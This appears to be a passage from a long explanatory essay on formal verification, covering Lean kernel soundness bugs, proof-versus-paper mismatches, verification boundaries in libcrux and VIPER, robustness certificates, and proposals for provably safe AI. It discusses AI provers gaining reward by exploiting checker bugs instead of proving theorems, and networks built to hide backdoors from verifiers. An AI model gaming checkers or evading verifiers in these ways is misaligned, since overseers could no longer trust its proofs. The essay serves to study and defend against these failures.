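The best-known case concerns the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, as in 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that contained no "sorry" and that Lean accepted. The proof was invalid because the kernel had skipped a check on an unusual kind of definition. Lean would have caught the error if the definition had reached the kernel in the ordinary way. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof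 of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers produced a fix within an hour, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in the discussion post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The table also draws on the release notes for The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

| Bug | Who found it | Would another check have caught it? |
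|---|---|---|
| Kernel, July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, comparator |
| Kernel, July (the Collatz case) | Ramana Kumar, with AI | Comparator alone, no. Nanoda, only in an up-to-date version |
| Kernel, September release | Daniel Selsam at OpenAI, with internal models | Yes, nanoda caught the known exploits |
| Kernel, September release | The same | Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
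| Memory management, September release | The same | Yes, any kernel that does not run on Lean's own runtime |

The security company Trail of Bits found another kind of fault, also with help from an AI model, and described it in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). A bug in a text-handling function outside the kernel let Lean's editor display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. People also found bugs in Rocq with AI help, so the problem isn't limited to Lean.

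For ordinary proofs, these discoveries change little. According to the September release notes, all three of that month's bugs need deliberately constructed input and matter for proofs from untrusted sources. An honest mistake is very unlikely to exploit a fault in the kernel by accident. The bugs were also in the program, not in the logic it implements. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites Benjamin Werner's result that a version of that logic can be translated into ordinary set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets.

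Proofs by AI systems need more suspicion. If developers reward a system for every proof the checker accepts, it earns as much for exploiting a bug in the checker as for a real proof, and it may find the bug first if the theorem is hard or false. A false proof that a lift controller is safe could easily go unnoticed because people expect that result, whereas a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts attention. Trying to prove the opposite conclusion, as in the earlier test for contradictory conditions, can also help here.

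A second kernel also helps, but less if it shares faults with the first. The Collatz code passed a week-old version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. Knight and Leveson's 27 versions of one program also shared faults.

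A large advantage of machine-checked proofs is that, after a kernel bug is fixed, anyone can rerun an old proof with little human work to learn whether it still passes. The September release added further internal checks and won't build with older versions of an arithmetic library whose bugs could make Lean accept something false. A reviewer should therefore record which versions of Lean and of any second kernel accepted a proof, and repeat the check after each soundness repair.

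### Written proofs that differ from their Lean versions

Authors often publish a readable proof together with a Lean version, but Lean checks only the Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a school-level theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a written proof that wrongly factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factors, and it compiled. Someone told only that "the proof compiles in Lean" might conclude that the written argument was right.

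Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches between the written paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The two arguments also rely on different infinite sums. Another estimate has a different form in Lean and a substantially different proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, so the result is proved even if a lemma in the paper turns out to be wrong.

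The mismatch matters to anyone who reuses part of the written proof. Suppose a car maker's written safety proof includes a lemma that the car stops within 60 metres, but the lemma in the checked version has 65. Both versions may support the same theorem about collisions, but an engineer who uses the 60-metre figure in another design is relying on a number that no proof assistant has checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is predicting whether any given program will ever stop and which no computer can solve in full. Like the theorem on hallucination, this result is about all possible cases and doesn't show how hard it is to compare one particular paper with its Lean code. They found the mismatch in derivatives with some help from ChatGPT, which pointed it out in less than four minutes. *Does the Proof Prove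 It That Way?* (2026) describes Pistis, a tool that makes the comparison more systematic by translating a written proof into Lean and requiring the result to meet five conditions of faithfulness. It followed the originals more closely than earlier tools did on proofs from three books of Euclid's *Elements*, and it also exposed errors in arguments written by people and by AI. The method covers only Euclidean geometry so far, and a person or a language model still has to judge whether the translation is faithful.

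A different solution is to treat the Lean code as the proof and the text as commentary. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) suggests that AI agents could write the Lean proof first and then generate a readable account from it. That would remove the temptation to assume that Lean has checked the text, which could still contain mistakes.

### The dispute over what checking achieves

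In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal verification could not make programs trustworthy in the way proofs make theorems trustworthy. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem, they wrote, because people read the proof, criticise it, simplify it and use it elsewhere. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody does this with them. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer added a separate objection, that a proof relates one formal object to another and cannot show that a formal object corresponds to a physical machine.

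*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) applies Fetzer's point to mathematics written by machines. To check mechanically that a formal statement captures an informal question, someone first has to write the question formally, and the same doubt applies to that version, so a person eventually has to judge what a formula means. According to the paper, AI now produces far more checked statements than people can judge. This is a good reason to do the first check in this sequence carefully, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that a statement, once understood, is true.

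DeMillo and Lipton renewed their argument in November 2026, after OpenAI posted its 722 papers. They object that formal definitions can be wrong, that the checker is itself a program, and that an unreadable proof is useless even if correct. They say a checked proof transmits "a single bit", namely whether the software accepted it.

The second objection is partly right. A reader has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the machine it runs on, and a false result in a shared library could spread to every proof that uses it. But DeMillo and Lipton overstate the case. They write that a reader must also trust the AI model's chain of reasoning, but the kernel checks the result however the model reached it. They attribute nanoda's failure in the Collatz case to blind spots it shared with Lean, whereas the developers describe two unrelated bugs. They also present OpenAI's withdrawal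 of several papers as evidence that the automated process is fragile. According to Xena, the three papers withdrawn over a sign error had no Lean code, so their failure counts in favour of machine checking.

Thomas Hales defends formal proof mainly for its reliability, which he considers the most important thing about mathematics. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal spheres, that depended on large computer calculations. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales then led a project to produce a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. AI agents have since formalised larger proofs in weeks.

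OCB2 and Adam offer some support to both sides. Human readers eventually found the mistakes in both and explained them well enough for others to repair the methods. But finding the mistake in OCB2 took 14 years, and the researchers who first repaired Adam's proof missed a second error in it. Formalisation can expose such gaps earlier. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports a Lean proof of a result from quantum computing, describes repairs made to several formal statements along the way, and includes 25 notes on gaps.

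The objection about usefulness is strongest in pure mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight, and that AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not. It is reasonable to want insight from mathematics, but its absence doesn't make a theorem less true. Benjamin Friedman takes a middle position in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this an appeal to authority, and says he does not *know* them until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

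Lift passengers are in a similar position to Friedman's, and they mostly need a trustworthy yes-or-no answer. The engineers who maintain the lift also need to understand why its four commands are safe, so that they can design a safe fifth one. If they add a fifth command, the proof assistant will reject the old proof wherever the new command breaks it, but they will still need that understanding to design the command.

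## Finding the line between proved and unproved code

A correct proof covers only the code it is about, and most products contain a lot of other code. The verification boundary separates the proved code from the rest. To draw it, a reviewer lists every part of the product that runs and asks what has been proved about each part, whether the proof is about the code itself or a model of it, whether the proof is rechecked when the code changes, and what the proof assumes.

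It helps to use fixed words for the strength of the evidence. a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide*, part of the documentation for the Jolt software, uses four. "Proven" means that a proof assistant derived the claim, and "checked" that a tool compares two things and rejects any unexpected difference. "Tested" means that a program tried some examples, and "trusted" that everyone assumes the part works. For the lift, the result might look like this:

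| Part | Evidence | Claim | When the part changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic of the four commands | Proven | The motor never runs with the door open | The proof runs again, and a failure blocks the change |
| Installed program | Checked | It is identical to the approved one | The controller compares them at every start |
| Code that reads the door sensor | Tested | It was right in 500 trials | Engineers repeat the trials once a year |
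| Compiler and processor | Trusted | They work as their manuals describe | Nothing |

The third row should worry the owner most. If someone rewrites the sensor code in March, nobody may test it until December.

Sometimes one version of a routine is proved and another is not. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, an AI system wrote the internal specifications and proofs for a production library without changing the code that runs. The proofs cover the portable version of the routines but not the versions written for processors with vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once. A computer that uses one of those versions is running unproved code.

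A theorem's conditions can also exclude cases that the code must handle. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines SP1, which produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor. Its makers had announced Lean proofs covering 62 processor instructions. One of these, JALR, adds two numbers and jumps to the resulting address. If the sum is odd, the RISC-V standard requires the processor to subtract 1, so a sum of 1001 means a jump to 1000. A standard set of tests revealed that SP1 omitted that step and rejected the jump. The theorem about JALR was still true, because it applied only when the sum was divisible by 4. According to a comment in the code, a newer version would allow the team to prove this condition. The practical harm may be small, since compilers almost never produce such jumps, but readers of the announcement had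 no reason to expect the exception.

### The VIPER microprocessor

The best-known dispute about a verification boundary concerns the VIPER microprocessor. Scientists at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, designed it in the 1980s for equipment whose failure could kill people. Its promoters advertised it as the first commercially available microprocessor with both a formal specification and a proof that the chip meets that specification. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie tells the story in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001).

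The designers described VIPER at four levels of detail, and the evidence became weaker towards the bottom.

| Level | What it describes | Evidence linking it to a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | How each instruction changes the memory and registers | None needed |
| Major-state machine | The stages of an instruction, such as fetching it from memory | Complete proof in the proof assistant HOL |
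| Block model | The registers, the arithmetic unit and their connections | Partial proof in HOL |
| Gate-level design | The individual logic gates | Simulation and informal argument |

Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge did the work in HOL. In a 1989 article she made much the same point as James Fetzer, that nothing can be proved about the physical chip, and added that the same is true of its designers' intentions. She also warned that the word "verified" could create a false sense of security.

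Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, of the company Computational Logic, then reviewed VIPER for NASA. They found no complete proof that the gate-level design implemented the top-level specification. The proof Cohn completed had no formal connection to the work on the lower levels, and that work did not cover resetting the processor or what happens when the memory fails to respond in time.

Charter Technologies, a small firm that had licensed VIPER from the Ministry of Defence, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that it had misrepresented the chip, in particular by claiming a proof. The ministry contested this. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof. MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted in 1987 that a court might soon have to decide that question.

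Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, defended VIPER by arguing that if only a formal derivation in a theorem prover counts as a proof, most of mathematics is unproved. That is a fair point about the word "proof", and the laboratory did have an argument that covered the design down to the gates. But whether or not that argument counts as a proof, an engineer choosing a chip for a reactor needs to know that the argument for the lowest level consisted largely of simulation.

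### Where testers have found faults

Several teams have tried to break verified software and recorded whether each fault was in proved or unproved code. The Csmith tests of the compiler CompCert, mentioned earlier, are the most favourable to proof. Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah reported more than 325 new bugs to the developers of the compilers they tested. Many of those in the other compilers were in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. The team found no wrong translations in CompCert's middle stages, which have proofs.

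The faults they found in CompCert were in parts without a proof. Some were in the front end, which reads the C program, and another was in the formal model of the PowerPC processor. For a program that needed a lot of working memory, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432. The model had left out the instruction's 16-bit limit, which allows only values from −32,768 to 32,767. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, rejected this one, so the mistake did no harm.

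In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington published a similar study of three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree, for example on the contents of a database. The team found 16 bugs through code review and testing.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and clients | 11 | A crash while the server is saving its state can lose data |
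| Specification | 3 | Nothing requires the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 2 | The tool reports success after the underlying prover has crashed |

The team found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the proofs covered them. Most of the bugs came from a false assumption about how the proved part fits together with its surroundings. The connecting code was a small fraction of everything the systems relied on without proof, so this finding helps a reviewer with little time decide where to look. The team built a tool to test those connections, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

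AI agents now do this kind of testing. In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) used a Claude agent to test lean-zip, a compression program that ten other AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. The Claude agent was given the code without the theorems and documentation, so that it would not give up on code it knew to be verified. Over a weekend it ran the program more than 105 million times on altered inputs and found no memory faults in the program's own code.

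It did find two faults outside the proofs. The module that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs, uses the file size stated in the archive without checking it. A 156-byte file can list its contents as several exabytes, and the program crashes when it tries to reserve that much memory.

The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it uses 24 for its own records. A 64-bit integer can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1, and a sum above that limit wraps around to zero and continues from there. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum becomes 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program read far more than that into them. An attacker can use a fault like this to overwrite other data. The fault affected every version of Lean up to then, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

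The theorem about lean-zip remains true of the program as Lean's logic describes it. It also never offered much protection against attackers, because it covers data that lean-zip itself compressed, and attackers supply files from elsewhere.

### The libcrux dispute

In those cases, outsiders could at least find out where the proofs ended. In 2026, there was a dispute over a library whose documentation put that boundary in the wrong place. The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library written in the programming language Rust. It includes ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signing messages. Both are US standards designed to resist quantum computers. A tool called hax translates the Rust code into F\*, a language with a built-in proof checker, and Cryspen proves properties of the translation. An older version of the libcrux documentation called it "the formally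 verified crypto library".

In November 2025 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that the ML-DSA code produced different keys from the same starting value on two kinds of computer. The cause was an unproved substitute for an instruction that some processors lack. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* reported more faults and accused Cryspen of overselling its proofs. *Verification Theatre* (2026), a paper on the case by Symbolic Software's Nadim Kobeissi, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related Cryspen library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unproved code and four in specifications and proofs.

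Several of the nine were at the boundary between proved and unproved code. In one, a proved decryption routine correctly returned an error for a damaged message, but the unproved code that called it crashed the program instead of passing the error on. In another, a message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which created the same weakness as the reset counter in Wi-Fi encryption.

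Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) describes a fault in how libcrux checked ML-DSA signatures. The standard requires a program to reject a signature that contains too large a number. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit is 130,994, but libcrux used 262,066. Because the format can't hold a number above 131,072, the test could never reject anything. A malicious signer could produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other software rejected. The build files for ML-DSA listed 27 modules for proof, including the arithmetic and the basic encoding, but not the top-level routines that sign messages, check signatures and generate keys.

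Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He argued that verified libraries do have bugs, and that these keep turning up in the unproved parts. His example was HACL\*, an older library that he helped to build and that Firefox and Linux use. It has 245,000 lines of proved source code, and its C code includes 1,800 lines of unproved supporting routines. In nine years of use, the team twice found mistakes in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the unproved routines. Of libcrux he wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code", and he invited readers to report any.

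Symbolic Software published three bugs that day in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs". One is in the specification of a step that expands a compressed number y by rounding 3329y/2ᵈ to the nearest whole number. If d is 4 and y is 1, this is 3329/16, or about 208.06, which rounds to 208. A program can round by adding half the divisor, here 8, then dividing and dropping the remainder. The specification instead added 1664, which is half of 3329, rounded down, and is the amount to add in the reverse step. It therefore required 312, while the Rust code correctly gives 208.

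The code and the specification disagreed, so no valid proof could have shown that the code met the specification. Cryspen's status page still listed that part as proved correct. According to Symbolic Software, the build system accepted the relevant file without checking its proofs. Checking them would also have revealed that the specification of encryption wrongly omitted a conversion, which the Rust code again performed correctly.

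The third fault was a lemma that falsely stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, are never larger than 1. Somebody had apparently copied it from the routine for 1-bit numbers. The status page listed this file as fully proved too, but a comment at the top of the file marked it "Lax". The build skipped the file's proofs by default because they were slow, and Symbolic Software found no automatic test that switched them on. Bhargavan had written that Cryspen accepts a change only after all the code has been reverified.

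A week later, Symbolic Software reported that a specification of multiplication in ML-DSA multiplied x by itself and ignored y, so that 3 times 5 came out as 9. Its conclusion that the proofs for some Intel processors would accept incorrect code is probably too strong, because the developers had hidden this definition from the automatic prover, which relied on separate unproved statements that describe multiplication correctly. The definition contradicts those statements, but this could do harm only if a proof used the definition itself. The contradiction does show that nobody had derived the statements from the definition, since they don't follow from it.

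Whether Bhargavan's sentence was false depends on what "verified code" includes. No one has shown that the running code was wrong in any of the four cases, so the sentence may be true of the code customers run. But he had counted HACL\*'s faulty specifications among its bugs, and by that standard libcrux had bugs too. The status page is harder to defend, because a customer who relied on its entry for the 12-bit routine was relying on a proof that had not been checked automatically.

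Symbolic Software isn't a neutral critic, because it sells security reviews and has since released a competitor to hpke-rs. Each side has also complained about the other's conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed repairs before adopting them, and Bhargavan asked reviewers to be constructive and patient. None of this affects the findings, which anyone can check by reading a few lines of public code. Cryspen repaired the two faults in ML-DSA's running code in March, and VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* lists repairs to several others. Cryspen's current documentation no longer calls the whole library verified. It marks each package as unproved, proved through HACL\* or mostly proved through hax, and warns that the code connecting users to the HACL\* routines may be unproved.

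Kobeissi has also studied the translation from Rust to F\*, which everyone has to trust. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* presents five small programs that pass ordinary tests although their proofs miss something important. One uses the encryption method ChaCha20, which shifts the bits of a number in a circle by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The F\* library declares this shift without defining what it does, so the proof would also succeed with 15, 11, 7 and 6, which would make a weak cipher. Kobeissi wrote the programs for this study, so they are evidence about hax, not about faults in libcrux. He also confirmed that hax produces real proof obligations for simple loops and arithmetic with explicit limits, and that F\* rejects code that violates them.

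### Amazon's list of exceptions

Kobeissi sorts the libcrux faults into five types of boundary failure and finds the same types in the cryptographic library of Amazon Web Services (AWS). In his view, the two projects differ in how they document the boundary, run the proofs and describe their scope.

AWS publishes a table that lists the functions it has verified, the processors and compiler settings each proof covers, and a named exception for every gap. As of May 2024, for example, the proof of the encryption method AES-GCM covered only 256-bit keys, messages made of whole 16-byte blocks, and Intel-type processors within a certain range. It did not cover the optional extra data that many applications send with a message. The proof for one type of digital signature assumed that a central calculation used in checking signatures was correct. That gap is about as serious as some of those in libcrux,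 but a customer could find it within a minute because AWS lists it.

The proofs also run automatically whenever someone changes the library. AWS (2024) reported that the run took about 30 minutes and that every proof had to pass before a developer could submit a change. In 2023, roughly 16 of 616 changes required repairs to the proofs, so maintaining them took modest work.

To test whether a project's proofs are actually checked, a reviewer can copy the project, change one number in a file that the documentation lists as proved, and run the usual build. If the build succeeds, either the specification permits the change or the build isn't checking the proof. Searching the files for commands that switch checking off, such as "admit" and "assume" in F\* or "sorry" in Lean, usually shows which. In libcrux, the false lemma about 12-bit numbers was in effect the same test, and it went undetected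 for almost a year.

### Robustness certificates and rounding

For neural networks, the boundary often lies between exact arithmetic and the arithmetic of a real processor. A robustness certificate is a proof that a network gives the same answer for every input close to a given one. For a photograph x₀ that the network classifies as a stop sign, it states that

score(stop sign, x) > score(any other class, x) for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

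If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, changing each pixel by up to 1% of the full range cannot make the network misread the sign. A program called a verifier calculates the smallest lead "stop sign" could have under any of these changes, and issues the certificate if that lead is above zero.

Many verifiers treat the network's numbers as exact, but processors round. The common single-precision format stores about seven significant digits. Suppose a network answers "stop sign" when a score exceeds 0.5, and calculates the score as

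(16,777,216 + x) − 16,777,216,

where x stays between 0.9 and 1 for every permitted change to the photograph. In exact arithmetic the score equals x, so the certificate is correct. But above 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 2 apart. The processor rounds 16,777,216.9 down to 16,777,216, subtracts, and gets 0. It fails to recognise the sign in every image that the certificate covers.

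Real networks rarely contain such large numbers, but small rounding errors can also make a verifier wrong. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed this in 2021 with networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a verifier only just certified it, then found a permitted change that made the running network give a different answer. In the same year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues used large numbers that cancel out, much as in the example above, to hide a back door in an otherwise normal network from a verifier that was supposed to find every violation.

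One fix is for the verifier to round outwards, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the example, it would find that 16,777,216 + x lies between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so the score lies between 0 and 2. Since 0 is below the threshold, it would not issue the certificate.

Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity showed in 2025 that this isn't sufficient. Outward rounding bounds the *exact* score, but the deployed network may add the same numbers in another order. If the verifier cancels the two large numbers first, it correctly finds a score between 0.9 and 1 and issues the certificate, but a processor that adds x first still gets 0. On graphics processors, the hardware often determines the order, which sometimes changes from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculation and change their behaviour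 accordingly, and these networks fooled every verifier the team tested.

A verifier can instead accept a certificate only if the score exceeds the threshold by more than the largest possible rounding error. When a processor adds n numbers, in whatever order, the error is at most about (n − 1) × u × S, where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is 2⁻²⁴ for single precision. In the example, n is 3 and S is about 33.6 million, so the error could be as large as 4. The score exceeds the threshold by as little as 0.4, so the verifier would reject the certificate. For a more typical sum of 1,000 numbers with an average absolute value of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.006. But errors can grow as they pass from layer to layer, so for a deep network this method may reject many correct certificates.

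Other repairs change the network. Zombori and colleagues suggested adding tiny random amounts to its weights. This disrupts a back door that depends on exact cancellation, but it proves nothing about other faults. Converting the network to whole numbers is more thorough, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. The verifier and the processor then do the same arithmetic, though the network usually becomes somewhat less accurate. If the maker keeps ordinary single-precision numbers, the certificate should at least list the processor, the precision and the software that fixes the order of the additions, and it should be reissued whenever one of these changes.

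## Applying the checks to proposals for provably safe AI

The designers of seL4 could specify what the kernel should do because they had planned every part of it. Nobody plans the inner workings of a language model that way, and its answers can affect people, markets and living things. Several researchers still want formal guarantees for advanced AI. Some describe guarantees that people might produce one day, while others offer theorems that a reviewer can examine now.

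### Proof as the only path to safety

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that people should run a powerful AI system only if it comes with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys stated rules. AI would first discover useful knowledge and algorithms, then rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof attached, and chips would run only code that has a valid proof. The code would generally not be a neural network, because language models look too messy inside to verify. "Provable contracts", meaning secure hardware that checks a proof or a signature before allowing an action, would control drones, laboratory machines and other dangerous equipment.

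The plan's main strength is that people can check a proof without trusting its author, even if the author is a hostile AI system. Tegmark and Omohundro also correctly predicted that AI would soon transform theorem proving, as the AI-written proofs about Signal show.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" does not claim to have proved any AI system safe. It calls itself a manifesto, concedes that some components don't exist yet, and ends with a list of unsolved problems. But it argues that no other approach can guarantee control. It bases this on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of some axioms can be proved from them. The paper reasons that because computers have a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI system may find it.

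The argument that every unproved system has a flaw to exploit is correct for a sealed computer described down to the last bit, but mistaken in general. A "model" in Gödel's completeness theorem is any situation that fits the axioms, so the lack of a proof shows only that the property fails in at least one such situation. Suppose the description of a lift leaves out the accuracy of the door sensor. Nobody can then prove the lift safe, because a lift with a bad sensor also fits the description, but the sensor in the actual lift may be perfectly good. Lack of a proof is still a reason for caution. A system with a proof may also have a flaw outside the description, as Spectre showed.

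### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, gives a more careful account. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The world model and the safety specification are the M and P of any formal guarantee.

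Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system that nobody can inspect |
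| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logical formulas in which neural networks recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties |
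| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context |

A high level is a goal, and listing it in the table doesn't show that anyone can reach it. Some levels also need the test for empty definitions. At level 4 of the specification, for example, "harm" could mean whatever a neural network labels as harm. Unless someone had checked those labels independently, the guarantee would resemble that of the chatbot company, which defined safe answers as the ones its own filter accepted.

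Verifiers also differ in the strength of the guarantees they provide. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay that defends the framework, distinguishes a proven upper bound on the probability of harm from a proof that an estimate will approach a correct bound as the computer runs longer. The second guarantee is weaker because it doesn't show how close the estimate has come, so the current estimate could be wrong by any amount.

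Dalrymple and colleagues describe their work as a position paper. They specify what a guarantee for an AI system would have to contain and argue that researchers could plausibly produce one.

### The critics' premises and the proponents' answers

Andrew Dickson, in an essay called *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubt that they can. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a testing library that about a million developers use, and supports formal verification as one method among several. Together, the two critics' case runs as follows:

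1. A proof is about a model of the world, and the model may be wrong.
2. Nobody has an adequate model of biology or of people.
3. Nobody has a formal definition of harm.
4. A prediction about the real world also needs its starting conditions, which nobody can measure completely.
5. Therefore nobody can prove that a general-purpose AI system will do no harm.

Both sides accept that a proof is about a model, but proponents reply that the model can use deliberately cautious bounds. Suppose an AI system controls the heater of an incubator that must stay below 50°C. The heater adds at most 3 degrees a minute, the temperature rises by at most 1 more degree after the heater goes off, and the thermometer is accurate to within 1 degree. A gatekeeper program allows another minute of heating only if the thermometer shows 44 or less. The real temperature is then at most 45, so it can reach at most 45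 + 3 + 1 = 49. The proof doesn't require knowing the exact starting temperature or understanding the AI system, and it holds whatever the system requests.

This is a good answer to the premise about starting conditions, at least for an incubator. It also avoids Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a network with billions of parameters is far too large to verify, because the proof covers only the gatekeeper. The guarantee still depends on the heater adding no more than 3 degrees. If a faulty heater can add 6, the incubator can reach 52. Defenders of the framework would therefore add a monitor that compares the real temperatures with the model's and switches to a simpler backup system if the two differ.

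People are harder to model than heaters. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a model that allows a whole range of human behaviour and proving safety for all of it. The seL4 proof similarly allows user programs to do anything with the memory they can access. This works because the kernel controls every route by which one program could damage another. A chatbot has no such control over its users. If the model of users lets them do anything after reading an answer, it includes some who hurt themselves whatever the answer was, so no chatbot could be proved safe. Restricting what users do in the model avoids this problem, but then someone has to justify the restriction.

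Dalrymple and colleagues make two further arguments about complexity. The first is that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a model good enough to plan one attack may be far from good enough to rule out every attack. The second is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the problem, and would prefer people to spend the time working out directly what might go wrong. These two activities overlap more than the dispute suggests, since auditing a world model consists largely of asking what might go wrong.

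Proponents of provably safe AI concede that harm is hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. For narrow uses, they recommend substitutes for harm, such as "the car does not collide with anything".

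Dickson also objects that the advocates promise a failure rate of zero. That fairly describes Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of actions that are "provably physically impossible", but not Dalrymple and colleagues, who accept probabilistic bounds. In one of their examples, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a system that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this bound is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. One remedy is to approve the system for short periods and verify it again before each new one. The value of ε still has to be justified, and testing cannot support very small values.

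The proponents' last answer, that AI will make proofs easy to produce, has held up well, but it helps with only one of the three parts. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann acknowledges that as proofs multiply, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. Hatfield-Dodds adds that verified tools don't remove the need for other safety work, because ordinary code is unlikely to match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying it out.

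A guarantee for the incubator could be sound and useful, but calling a general-purpose assistant "guaranteed safe" would be pseudo-rigorous until somebody defined harm and specified how its users might behave.

### DNA synthesis

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate their plan with a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus and order its DNA from a laboratory. Under the plan, design software would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety.

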